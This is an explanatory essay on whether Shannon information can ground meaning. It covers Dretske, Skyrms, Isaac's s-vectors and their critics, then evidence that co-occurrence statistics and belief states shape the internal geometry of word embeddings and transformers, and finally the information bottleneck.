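Hardly any real signal meets Dretske's definition, a difficulty Scarantino calls the Stringency Problem. Dretske tried to reduce it by treating some things, such as the soundness of a doorbell's wires, as fixed conditions of the channel. But children sometimes ring doorbells and run away, and whether such children are around is not a fixed condition. Dretske also offered a version of the definition in which a law of nature must guarantee the connection between a signal and what it indicates, and even fewer signals meet that version.

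Scarantino and Piccinini drop the requirement of certainty. On their account, a signal such as a light carries natural information about rain if rain is more probable with the signal than without it, whether or not it rains on that occasion. They still deny that a light that is on in dry weather carries the information *that* it is raining. They accept this weaker notion because it explains behaviour. People answer the door because a visitor is probably there, and animals run from sounds that are only sometimes made by predators.

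### Skyrms's signals

Brian Skyrms, in *Signals* (2008), a draft of the book he published in 2010, goes further than Grice or Dretske: "I say that all meaning is natural meaning." He accepts that conventions exist but regards them as products of evolution and learning. His argument uses a game the philosopher David Lewis devised in 1969. A sender sees which of two states the world is in and chooses one of two signals, neither of which means anything at the start. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Both players gain if the act suits the state.

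In one version, the players learn by drawing coloured balls from urns. The sender has an urn for each state, and the receiver has one for each signal. The colour of the ball determines what the player does, and after a success each player adds another ball of the same colour to the urn they drew from. Skyrms reports a proof that, when the two states are equally likely, the players arrive at a working code with probability 1. Chance determines which of the two possible codes they reach, because swapping the signals changes neither player's payoff.

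For Skyrms, the content of a signal is the way it changes the probabilities of the possible states. Birch illustrates this with an alarm call and four states: an eagle nearby, a leopard, a snake, or no predator. The content is a list of log ratios, one for each state, such as (1.0, 0.26, −1.32, −1.32). If the four states were equally likely beforehand, this call raises the probability of an eagle from 25% to 50% and that of a leopard to 30%, and lowers the other two to 10% each. When a call rules out a state, the entry for that state is minus infinity, and Skyrms says the call has the propositional content that one of the remaining states obtains. Dretske's kind of information is a special case of Skyrms's account.

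### Isaac's s-vector

Isaac (2017), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, turns this into a general theory of natural meaning. The s-vector of an event e is

ν(e) = ⟨ log₂ P(e₁|e)/P(e₁), log₂ P(e₂|e)/P(e₂), … ⟩

with an entry for every event to which the probabilities apply. Each entry is the surprisal of an event before e occurs minus its surprisal afterwards, so it is a pointwise mutual information. Isaac's central claim is that e means ν(e).

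Isaac argues that the theory looks natural in the light of its other history. While Shannon was working on communication, Alan Turing and colleagues at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, secretly developed much the same mathematics to break the German Enigma cipher. I. J. Good, who worked with Turing, later published an account of it. Shannon needed equipment that would carry any message, so averages were what mattered. The codebreakers had a particular string of letters and needed to know how strongly it supported one setting of the Enigma machine over the others. They called this the weight of evidence. (Good generally used that term for the log of the factor by which evidence multiplies the odds. The warning light raises the odds of rain from 1 to 9, which gives 3.17 bits, whereas Isaac's log ratio of probabilities gives 0.85.)

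For the warning light, the s-vectors contain the pointwise values from the earlier table. Weighting the entries by the probabilities of rain and dry weather after the signal gives their average.

| Signal | Entry for rain | Entry for dry | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | +0.85 | −2.32 | 0.531 |
| Off | −2.32 | +0.85 | 0.531 |
| On, after rewiring | −2.32 | +0.85 | 0.531 |

In the last row, the town where "on" means dry has rewired its light to fit that convention. The entries for "on" have swapped, but the average is unchanged. This average is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, and Isaac points out that averaging erases the particular content of the signal. The relabelling argument therefore does not apply to the unaveraged log ratios, which are equally part of Shannon's theory.

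Before the rewiring, however, the lights in the two towns behaved identically, so "on" had the same s-vector in both, although people took it to mean opposite things. This is expected, because Isaac's theory covers only natural meaning. Skyrms also counts the information that a signal carries about what the receiver will do. "On" makes people more likely to carry umbrellas in one town and less likely in the other. A table that included umbrellas would therefore distinguish the two conventions, but only by recording how people use the light.

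### How far the vector behaves like a meaning

Isaac holds that a semantics must give each signal a unique object that captures everything it conveys and can be compared with the world. The s-vector does this and also allows for degrees of synonymy. Dark clouds and low pressure both indicate rain, so their vectors are similar. Isaac adds that researchers have used a slightly modified version of these vectors, calculated from which words occur together, to answer synonym questions.

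Meaning usually has a direction. The word "dog" refers to dogs, but dogs do not refer to the word. Correlation has no direction, and the log ratio is the same both ways:

P(rain|on)/P(rain) = P(on|rain)/P(on)

Isaac answers that the light means a change in probabilities, not rain itself, and that a change in probabilities is not a sign of anything. This creates an asymmetry between the light and what it means, but rain is still as much a sign of the light as the light is of rain. Isaac accepts that, and gives the example of someone who sees flames through the window of a fire-resistant door and takes them as a sign of smoke. On this view, every event has content, and organisms sort events into signs and things signified according to what they can easily detect and what matters to them.

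Without such sorting, it is hard to say what the light is about. The full s-vector of "on" includes an entry for the light's being on, which is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, more than the 0.85 bits for rain. No event can have a higher entry. If we took the light to be about the event whose probability rises most, we would therefore conclude that it signals itself. Skyrms's version avoids this by listing the signals separately from the states they are about.

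The vectors also lack rules of composition. In ordinary semantics, the meanings of p and q determine the meaning of "p and q", but the separate s-vectors do not determine the joint one. Suppose a town has two warning lights, each right on 90% of days, so that "on" has the same s-vector for both. If their errors are independent, both lights being on makes rain 98.8% probable. If one light always copies the other, rain is still only 90% probable. Negating a message also does not simply reverse its effect on the probabilities. Learning that a die came up two makes it certain that the number is even, but learning that it did not come up two lowers the chance of an even number only from 50% to 40%.

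Isaac thinks it would be "logico-chauvinism" to deny that the theory is a semantics for this reason. That reply is fair for smoke and clouds, which have no grammar, but it would not help with language, because people understand sentences that have never been used before and so have no frequencies. Isaac does not claim that s-vectors capture the full conventional meaning of words.

### Objections about labels and final probabilities

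Gualtiero Piccinini and Andrea Scarantino classify Shannon's notion of information as non-semantic. *The relevance of communication theory for theories of representation* (Mann 2023) quotes them as saying that it "does not capture, nor is it intended to capture" the meaning of signals. They argue that Shannon's theory applies to any set of outcomes with probabilities, whether or not the outcomes stand for anything outside the set. Isaac replies that correlated outcomes still carry information about one another, which codebreakers use when one part of a message helps them decipher another. But a fair coin toss that is independent of everything else still has an entropy of 1 bit, and its s-vector has non-zero entries only for events that involve the toss itself. Isaac's slogan "where there is information, there is information content" is therefore too strong if it is meant to cover information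 about other things.

Scarantino objects that a list of numbers does not identify which states have become more or less probable. For example, the lamp on the safe door has the same two numbers as the rain light. Scarantino acknowledges that adding the names of the states solves this. The objection that someone has to write those names down is weak for natural signs, because the name "rain" records which event the light correlates with, and that correlation exists whether or not anyone writes it down.

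Peter Godfrey-Smith points out that receivers mostly want to know how probable a state is after the signal, and the log ratio gives only the change. In the town where it rains on one day in ten, "on" raises the probability of rain from 10% to 50%. The entry for rain is 2.32, much higher than the 0.85 in the rainier town, where the same signal makes rain 90% probable. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs the final probability. But if final probabilities alone were the content, a broken light that is always on would have content in the rainier town, where it leaves the probability of rain at 50%, even though nobody could learn anything from it. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) uses final probabilities but adds a rule that a signal has no informational content if it changes none of them. Scarantino counts both the change and the final probability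 as content.

Godfrey-Smith sees no need to choose one measure as *the* content. Isaac prefers log ratios, partly because they do better in the word experiments. The dispute matters less than it seems, because anyone who knows the initial probabilities can calculate either measure from the other.

### The problem of misrepresentation

A more serious difficulty is that meaningful signals can be false. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and Birch notes that they sometimes give the leopard call on seeing a cheetah. Intuitively, that call is false, but it correlates with cheetahs as well as leopards, so the probabilities seem to support only the content "leopard or cheetah", which would make the call true.

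Birch proves that on Skyrms's account no signal can have false propositional content. A warning light has the content that the weather is not dry only if the probability of dry weather, given that the light is on, is zero. Skyrms treats probabilities as actual frequencies, so a light with this content is never on in dry weather, the only case in which the content would be false. The light in the example is sometimes on in dry weather, so its propositional content is only that the weather is either rainy or dry. Lowering the standard from certainty to, say, 99% would allow for error, but it would bring back the failures of copying and conjunction that worried Dretske.

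Isaac replies that natural meaning need not allow for error of this kind. If "on" means that rain has become more probable, then a false alarm on a dry day is still correct, because rain follows that signal nine times in ten. This preserves Grice's idea that natural meaning implies truth.

Deception is harder for this view to explain. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of *Photinus* females and eat the males that respond. The flash raises both the probability that a willing mate is present and the probability that a predator is, so its s-vector is accurate. Skyrms at first called such signals half-truths. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, concede that treating the information as the content would "obliterate useful distinctions". In some species, most alarm calls are false, and a theory that relied on overall frequencies would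 give those calls the wrong content. Skyrms and Barrett instead determine the content from cases in which the sender and receiver have the same interests. On their account, "wolf" means wolf because of how people use the word in those cases, however often a boy uses it to cause alarm.

Birch's own solution is to ask what information a signal would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, a stable arrangement in which every state has its own signal. Skyrms and Barrett object that the nearest such arrangement might assign a signal to a state in which nobody ever sends it. Both proposals make false content possible, but they need facts about the players' interests or how their behaviour might evolve, and a table of signals and weather contains neither. Other theories explain error by a signal's biological or learned function, which is also missing from the table.

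### Errors when the statistics change

Isaac makes another suggestion, which explains misrepresentation using only probabilities. Shannon's theory assumes that a source is ergodic, meaning that its statistics are stable and its long-run frequencies reveal them. Real sources may not be ergodic. Suppose that damp gets into the warning light's wiring, and after years of being right on 90% of days, the light is right on only 60%. "On" now raises the probability of rain from 50% to 60%, which gives an s-vector of (0.26, −0.32). If the signal's content is still (0.85, −2.32), because its earlier record supports that content, the signal misrepresents how much "on" changes the probabilities.

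This is a real mismatch between content and world, but it is not the kind of error philosophers wanted to explain. By this standard, a damp light that comes on during a downpour would misrepresent the world even though its warning is true, while a working light that comes on in sunshine would not misrepresent it even though its warning is false.

It is also unclear why the earlier record should determine the content. If the current frequencies determine it, the mismatch disappears. If the whole record does, and the two periods are equally long, the light has been right on 75% of days and its vector is (0.58, −1), which fits neither period. Using the earlier record would make sense if someone had learned to read the light during those years, but then the content would depend partly on the learner's history. Isaac presents the idea as a conjecture and leaves the full analysis to future research.

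### Which events and which days

All these calculations start from a list of events and their probabilities. Isaac takes the list as given, as Shannon did. In a signalling game, the modeller chooses it, and Birch acknowledges that identifying the relevant states is much harder outside simple models. The rain light, for example, also carries information about wet streets. If streets are wet on every rainy day and, because of street cleaning, on one dry day in ten, the entry for wet streets is 0.73, not far below the 0.85 for rain. Isaac could include both and add separate entries for drizzle and heavy rain. But then the light signals all of them to different degrees, and nothing in the vector makes the light about rain in particular.

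The probabilities also depend on which days we count. In a town where it rains on half the days of the year but on only one day in ten in July, the entry for rain is 0.85 over the whole year and 2.32 in July. A warning on 10 July belongs to both sets of days. For someone who has already seen the rain, the light doesn't change the probability of rain, so the entry is zero.

Scarantino therefore treats natural information as a relation between a signal, a state and background data. Once the data are fixed, the information is objective. Dretske similarly compared information to weight, which differs between the earth and the moon without being subjective. But Scarantino accepts that information is then not independent of possible interpreters. Isaac holds that it is independent of them, since correlations exist whether or not any organism detects them. The correlations do exist independently,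 but they do not determine which events and which days should count. An animal's senses and needs narrow the choice. The people who installed the warning light made the choice when they decided that it should be about rain.

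## How statistics of the data shape a model's internal geometry

Both choices are easier with text. The events are the words in a vocabulary, and the record is a corpus, the collection of texts in which researchers count those words. Researchers still have to choose the corpus and decide how close together two words must be to count as a pair. They can then calculate log ratios for thousands of words and compare them with human judgements of meaning, or with the internal structure of networks trained on text.

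### Word vectors from counts

Bullinaria and Levy, in *Extracting Semantic Representations from Word Co-occurrence Statistics* (2007), counted how often words occur near each other in the British National Corpus, about 90 million words of varied English. They gave each word a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each context word. They tried four kinds of entry: the probability of the context word near the target word, the ratio of that probability to the context word's overall probability, the logarithm of that ratio (the PMI), and positive PMI, which replaces negative values with zero. They combined these with various measures of distance between vectors.

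They gave 14 combinations the same four tests. One had 80 synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language, such as which of four words is closest in meaning to "enormously". Another checked whether words were closer to related words than to random ones, such as whether "lettuce" was closer to "cabbage" than to a random word. The other two sorted words into 53 categories of meaning, such as metals and fruits, and into 12 parts of speech.

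| Entries and distance measure | Synonyms | Related words | Categories | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive PMI, cosine | 1st | 1st | 1st | 4th |
| Positive PMI, Euclidean | 6th | 9th | 6th | 10th |
| Positive PMI, city-block | 9th | 7th | 9th | 14th |
| PMI, city-block | 13th | 10th | 13th | 9th |
| PMI, Euclidean | 14th | 13th | 14th | 6th |

Positive PMI did best on all three tests of meaning when combined with cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It scored 85.0% on the synonym questions, while applicants to US universities from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5%. With only the 150 or so most common context words, mostly grammatical ones like "the" and "of", the score was still about 65%.

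Isaac cites these word experiments in support of the s-vector. But the s-vector's entries are plain PMI values, and plain PMI came last on synonyms and categories. Isaac acknowledges this and blames the limited data. In a small sample, two words may occur together less often than they would in the long run, and the resulting large negative entries push similar words apart.

That may be part of the explanation, but the published comparison does not settle it, because it tests plain PMI only with Euclidean and city-block distance, and positive PMI also did much worse with those measures than with cosine. Plain PMI also did better than positive PMI at sorting words into parts of speech under both measures, so its negative entries contain some useful information. Levy and Goldberg (a different Levy), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), point out that all verbs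 tend not to follow words like "the", which helps to identify them as verbs. They also suggest that people judge similarity mostly by positive associations. People easily connect "Canada" with "snow", but few would think of "desert" as a word that rarely appears with "Canada". If so, positive PMI would match human judgements better even with unlimited data. The experiment is good evidence that log ratios contain a lot of information about similarity of meaning, but weaker evidence that the full s-vector is the right way to represent it.

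### How word2vec approximates a PMI matrix

Bullinaria and Levy calculated PMI explicitly, but word2vec, a program that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, arrives at it without being designed to. It gives each word a short vector, called an embedding, and each context word another. It trains on real pairs of nearby words and, for each real pair, k fake pairs with a random context word. It adjusts the vectors to make their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) high for real pairs and low for fake ones.

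Levy and Goldberg worked out what the dot products should be at the end of training. Suppose a word w and a context word c occur together n times in the corpus, and would do so m times if words were paired at random. Training then includes this pair n times as a real pair and about km times as a fake one, so the odds that it is real are n to km. Word2vec treats the dot product as the logarithm of these odds, so the best value is

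w·c = log n/(km) = PMI(w,c) − log k

When k = 1, this is exactly the PMI. If we put the PMI of every pair of word and context word in a table, or matrix, word2vec is trained to find two sets of vectors whose dot products reproduce the entries. This is called factorising the matrix.

For example, suppose a tiny corpus consists only of the names of the four seasons, all equally common. Each name occurs near itself 1.5 times as often as chance would predict, near the neighbouring seasons exactly as often as chance, and near the opposite season half as often. The PMI matrix in bits is:

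| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.585 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.585 | 0 | −1 |
| Summer | −1 | 0 | 0.585 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.585 |

Vectors with four entries can reproduce this matrix exactly. If each vector can have only two entries, the least-squares fit puts winter at (0.89, 0), spring at (0, 0.89), summer at (−0.89, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.89). The dot products are then 0.79, 0 and −0.79 instead of 0.585, 0 and −1. The seasons lie in order around a circle, with winter opposite summer.

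Real embeddings are also approximations, because they have far fewer entries than there are words. They can't match the PMI of pairs that never occur together, which is minus infinity. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia with k = 1. Vectors with 1,000 entries missed the best possible value of the training objective by 7.4%, and vectors with 100 entries by 31.4%.

A closer fit to word2vec's training objective did not always produce better vectors. Levy and Goldberg also tested a version of positive PMI that came within 0.0001% of the objective's best value. It matched people's ratings of word similarity about as well as word2vec did, but on grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", its best score was 46.6%, compared with 62.7% for word2vec. They suspect that word2vec does better on these analogies because it gives more weight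 to frequent pairs. PMI therefore explains word2vec's objective, but not everything about its vectors.

### Circles for months and maps for places

Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector. Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that compute a new vector for each token at every layer, based on the text before it. Researchers have found that in these models the vectors for the months lie in a circle, those for historical years lie along a curve, and a linear formula can recover a city's latitude and longitude from its vector.

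Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain these shapes by a symmetry in the text. How often two months occur together, compared with chance, depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so the value for January and March is about the same as for June and August. The matrix for the months therefore has the same form as the one for the seasons, with each row repeating the row above, shifted one place to the right.

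The main patterns in any such matrix are waves. In a word embedding, a month at angle θ in the yearly cycle has the coordinates

(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …)

The numbers a₁, a₂ and so on depend on how quickly co-occurrence declines with distance, and they get smaller for faster waves. The first two coordinates are therefore the largest and trace a circle, and the later ones add ripples. Years do not repeat, so they form an open curve instead. Places vary in two dimensions, and their strongest patterns are gradual changes across the map.

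Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with embeddings trained on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia, using a statistic close to PMI. They also examined Gemma 2 2B, a 2-billion-parameter transformer, with prompts such as "The month of the year is January". For the US states, they added EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that represents whole texts as vectors. The predicted shapes appeared in all of these models, although the proofs cover only word embeddings. The predictions also required estimates of how fast co-occurrence declines, which the researchers made from the data for months and years and by eye for the states.

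The exceptions also make sense. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia covers them so often that those years break the symmetry. "May" is out of place among the word embeddings because it is also a verb. This problem disappears in Gemma, where the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

Word embeddings can recover the circle of months from other seasonal words, without relying on passages that list the months in order. Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance, and embeddings with 1,000 entries still placed the months in a circle in the right order. Many other words carry seasonal information. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" shows the opposite pattern. The co-occurrences among the months are only 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries, so changing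 them hardly affects a pattern that so many words share. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The experiment changed the matrix behind the word embeddings and did not retrain a transformer.

### Hierarchies of concepts

Many concepts form a tree. An owl is a bird, for example, and a bird is an animal. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, take such trees from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations. They find that words occur together less often, on average, the further apart they are in the tree. For a small tree of organisms, their fitted curve gives a co-occurrence score of about 0.57 for a parent and child, such as "animal" and "bird". It gives 0.17 for "bird" and "fish", and 0.01 for "bird" and "flower".

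They prove that this decline produces a particular order of patterns in word embeddings. In the organism tree, the strongest pattern has the same sign for every word, and its size depends only on how general the word is. The next pattern is positive for animals and negative for plants, or the reverse. Later patterns separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Broad distinctions come first because more words share them.

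Nava and Wyart tested this on trees of 15 words, with up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. The main patterns in word2vec-style embeddings matched the theory much better than they did after the words were shuffled. The same was true of Gemma 2B's unembeddings, the fixed vectors the model uses to score each possible next token.

Other researchers had explained such geometry by its usefulness. If the difference between "bird" and "animal" is at right angles to "animal", a model can change which animal it represents without changing the fact that it is an animal. Nava and Wyart found roughly the same right angles in vectors calculated only from their co-occurrence curve. Transformers may still use the arrangement, but its presence is not evidence that they developed it because it is useful.

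Both theories predict one vector per word and leave out much of what a transformer does with context. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied 23 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how the vectors for about 1,000 words moved when the prompt changed from a neutral one to one about, for example, feelings or physical properties. The vectors moved in many directions, and the most common direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation. They also report that the geometry shared by different models cannot be reduced to co-occurrence statistics, so pairwise counts explain only part of the geometry of large models.

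### Structure that appears and then fades

Long contexts pose another problem for explanations based on co-occurrence. A passage of several hundred words will probably occur only once in the training data, followed by one next word. No other passage shares its statistics. In classification experiments, networks trained long enough on examples with a single correct label tend to place all the labels equally far apart, so an image classifier would place cars as far from trucks as from dogs. Yet language models clearly represent similarities between contexts.

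*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studied this with small transformers and three artificial languages. In the simplest language, an input such as "768 dark-red small-circle" has the label "red circle". There are 800 inputs and eight labels, one for each combination of two colours and four shapes. Each input has a different number, so no context appears twice. Judged by the labels alone, a red circle has no more in common with a red square than with a blue star.

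Early in training, the networks nevertheless grouped inputs by colour and shape. After 30 passes through the data, the similarity between two inputs' vectors in the largest network closely matched the number of attributes the inputs shared. By 10,000 passes this pattern had weakened, and the vectors were closer to equally spaced. The pattern strengthened and then weakened in a similar way for the other two languages, which had simple grammars, although some narrow networks kept more of the early structure.

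Zhao and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simpler model without attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different tokens. They proved that, under certain assumptions about the starting point, the first training step moves this model's geometry towards the similarities between inputs. If training reaches the best possible solution, only the labels determine the geometry. The same data can therefore produce different geometries, depending on when training stops. It is unclear how far this applies to large language models, which see most of their training text only once or a few times but see many short contexts repeatedly, with different next words.

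### Belief states

Co-occurrence counts treat text as a collection of pairs. A predictor can do better by keeping track of everything it has seen so far. Suppose the weather has an 80% chance of staying the same from one day to the next, and an observer sees only the warning light, which is right on 90% of days, as before. Together, the weather and the light form a hidden Markov source, which moves at random among hidden states (here rain and dry) and produces a visible signal at each step.

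If the observer starts at 50% and the light is on, the probability of rain rises to 90%. By the next morning it has fallen to 74%, because the weather may have changed. If the light is on again, the probability rises to 96%, and if it is off, it falls to 24%. After "off" and then "on", it is 76%. The probabilities that the observer gives to the hidden states, such as 0.96 for rain and 0.04 for dry, are called a belief state. In general, the belief state η changes after a signal x to

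η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each hidden state to each other one while producing x. The denominator, where **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

With two hidden states, a belief state is a point on a line, and with three it is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer to predict the next token from a source with three hidden states. The possible belief states for this source form a fractal inside the triangle. The team then fitted a probe, a simple model that predicts a chosen property from a network's activity. Their probe was a linear regression from the 64 numbers in the network's final layer to the three probabilities that make up a belief state. The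 predicted points formed the same fractal.

A regression with so many inputs might produce an impressive picture by chance, so the team ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the probe to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

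With another source, the network represented more than its next prediction. This source produces two random binary digits and then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The first digit of each group doesn't help predict the second, but it helps determine the third, so 0 and 1 lead to different belief states with the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. To find this geometry, the team had to combine activity from all the layers, because the final layer doesn't need distinctions that don't affect the next-token prediction.

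Word embeddings approximate the log ratios that Isaac prefers, but the belief states in these networks are final probabilities, which Godfrey-Smith emphasised.

Later work has extended the finding. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in recurrent networks, which process one token at a time. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used more realistic data, written by a language model that the researchers steered through eight hidden states arranged in a ring. A second model, trained on this text, developed a noisier version of the ideal observer's belief states. A control model that had seen the eight states equally often could also estimate the current state fairly well. The second model did better by about 0.08 in R², which the researchers attribute to its having learned how each state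 limits the next. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to agents that exchange information, whose separate beliefs are parts of a belief state for the whole group.

The most direct evidence about large transformers comes from Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six existing language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, without further training, prompts of 20,000 letters generated by hidden Markov sources. Of the 40 sources, 30 were of new types unlikely to be in the models' training data. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. By then, linear probes could recover the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and source.

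Balcells and colleagues also tested whether the models used this information by replacing the part of the activity that the probe had identified. Predictions stayed about as good with values for the correct belief state, but became much worse with values for an unrelated one. This is stronger evidence than the probe alone, which might have found information that the models did not use. However, the team had chosen sources that the models could predict well, and the smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, did worse. On 10 of the 20 sources in two of the four families, it predicted no better than a method that uses only the previous letter.

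### Structure without reference

In all these studies, probabilities in the data predict how a model arranges words or states relative to one another, but the arrangement alone does not identify them. If the lamp on the safe door followed the same hidden Markov source as the warning light, a network trained on either record would have the same belief states to learn. Researchers using a probe can label one end of the line "rain" only because they know what the source was.

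The circle of months has the same limitation. The symmetry that creates the circle also lets us move every name one place around it without changing any distances. Real text is not perfectly symmetrical, so "snow" would help locate December, but "snow" is another word. Bullinaria and Levy suggest adding information from perception, so that words could co-occur with sights and sounds as well as other words.

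Karkada and colleagues go further and describe the colour wheels that researchers have found in language models as "a form of perceptual grounding". A wheel shows that a model trained only on text has learned which colours people perceive as similar. But if every colour name moved a third of the way around an evenly spaced wheel, so that "red" took the place of "green", the wheel would have the same shape. Whether the rest of language could rule out such changes, and so connect "red" to red things, is a separate question.

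## The view that meaning is what compression for a purpose keeps

Another way to connect Shannon's quantities with meaning starts from a purpose, whereas the belief states and circles of months in trained networks reflect regularities in the data whether or not anyone has a use for them. A summary has to keep some differences and drop others, and on this view the meaningful differences are the ones worth keeping for the purpose at hand. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) formalised this idea in *The information bottleneck method*. They noted that many people considered information theory "almost irrelevant for the question of meaning", but argued that the theory of approximate compression already offers a way to approach that question.

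### Rate-distortion theory

The source coding theorem applies when the receiver must recover a message exactly, but often an approximation is enough. Princeton's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* uses the example of MP3 files, which save space by leaving out frequencies that people cannot hear. Rate-distortion theory gives the fewest bits an approximation needs.

The theory requires a distortion function d(x,t), which states the cost of describing x as t. If X is the original and T is the compressed description, the rate is their mutual information, and the rate-distortion function is

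R(D) = min I(X;T), with the average of d(x,t) no greater than D

The minimum is over every possible rule for choosing descriptions, including rules that involve chance.

Suppose someone in the rainy town keeps a compressed record of the weather, and each wrong entry counts as an error of 1. If the record may be wrong on one day in ten, the smallest possible rate is 0.531 bits a day. The warning light carries exactly that much, so no record at that rate could be wrong less often than the light.

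Now suppose the record is for a farmer who is trying to keep hay dry and loses 5 when it rains without warning and 1 when there is a false alarm. With the light's pattern of errors, the farmer loses an average of 0.30 a day. Another record has the same rate but a different pattern of errors, and with it the average loss is 0.13 a day.

| | Both errors cost 1 | Missed rain costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in bits a day | 0.531 | 0.531 |
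| Rainy days marked dry | 10% | 0.02% |
| Dry days marked rainy | 10% | 26% |
| Chance of rain when marked rainy | 90% | 79% |
| Chance of dry weather when marked dry | 90% | 99.97% |

The weather and the number of bits are the same in both columns. The best record differs only because the farmer minds one mistake more than the other. The theory does not specify how much each mistake matters, so purpose enters Shannon's framework through the distortion function.

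Tishby and colleagues saw this as the theory's main problem, since an arbitrary distortion function amounts to "arbitrary feature selection". In many cases nobody knows the right function. For example, a transcript of speech has far lower entropy than the sound, but no one can write down how much each small change in the sound wave matters to a listener trying to follow the words.

### The information bottleneck

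They solved this by replacing the distortion function with a second variable Y, the relevance variable. For speech, Y could be the words or the speaker's identity. The joint probabilities of X and Y then determine which features of X matter.

The compressed description T depends only on X, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot carry more information about Y than X does. The aim is to make I(X;T) as small as possible while keeping I(T;Y) at some chosen level. The usual way to handle such a constraint is to give it a weight, β, and combine the two terms. The information bottleneck method therefore minimises

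I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

This is still a rate-distortion problem, because the information about Y that the compression loses is an average divergence:

I(X;Y) − I(T;Y) = average of D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))

I(X;Y) is fixed, so keeping information about Y means keeping this divergence small. The cost of describing x as t is therefore the difference between what x and t each predict about Y. Two inputs that predict the same thing about Y can share a description at no cost. The best rule for assigning descriptions satisfies

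p(t|x) = p(t) 2^(−βD) / Z(x)

where D is the divergence for that x and t, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Tishby and colleagues stress that they did not assume this measure of distortion, which follows from the objective.

The weight β sets how many bits of description one bit about Y can justify. If β is 1 or less, the best solution puts everything into a single category, because I(T;Y) can never exceed I(X;T), so the information gained about Y never outweighs the added description. As β rises, T keeps finer distinctions, until it keeps everything in X that helps to predict Y. Armano (2025), in *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons*, repeats the criticism that researchers usually choose β by experiment, with little theory to guide them.

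### Four animals and one bit

If an animal is equally likely to be a robin, a sparrow, a trout or a salmon, identifying it takes 2 bits. We could compress its identity to 1 bit to predict whether it is a bird or a fish, or to predict whether its name begins with "s".

| Categories | I(X;T) | I(T;Y), bird or fish | I(T;Y), begins with "s" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, sparrow / trout, salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 |
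| Robin, trout / sparrow, salmon | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robin, salmon / sparrow, trout | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All four separate | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All four together | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 2, the best categories for either purpose score 1 − 2 = −1, while four separate categories and a single category both score 0. Each purpose therefore leads to a 1-bit description that keeps 1 bit of relevant information, but one description groups the robin with the sparrow and the other groups it with the trout. Since the amounts of information are identical, the difference in meaning comes from the relevance variable.

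Choosing Y also settles whether the light is about rain or wet streets, which the s-vector left open. But the resulting categories do not show which Y someone chose, because compressing the animals to predict whether they have feathers gives the same groups as compressing them to predict whether they are birds. Whoever supplies Y must also already be able to tell birds from fish.

### Colour names

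If people's categories are efficient for some purpose, we should be able to predict them by choosing the right Y. Colour is a good test because languages divide it in many ways. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) used the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips, along with similar data for American English.

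In their model, a speaker looks at a chip and has a range of similar colours in mind, because perception is imprecise. The speaker chooses a word, and the listener uses it to infer that range. Here X is the speaker's mental state, T is the word and Y is the colour. The complexity of a vocabulary is I(X;T), and its accuracy is I(T;Y). The distances between colours come from a standard model of human colour perception.

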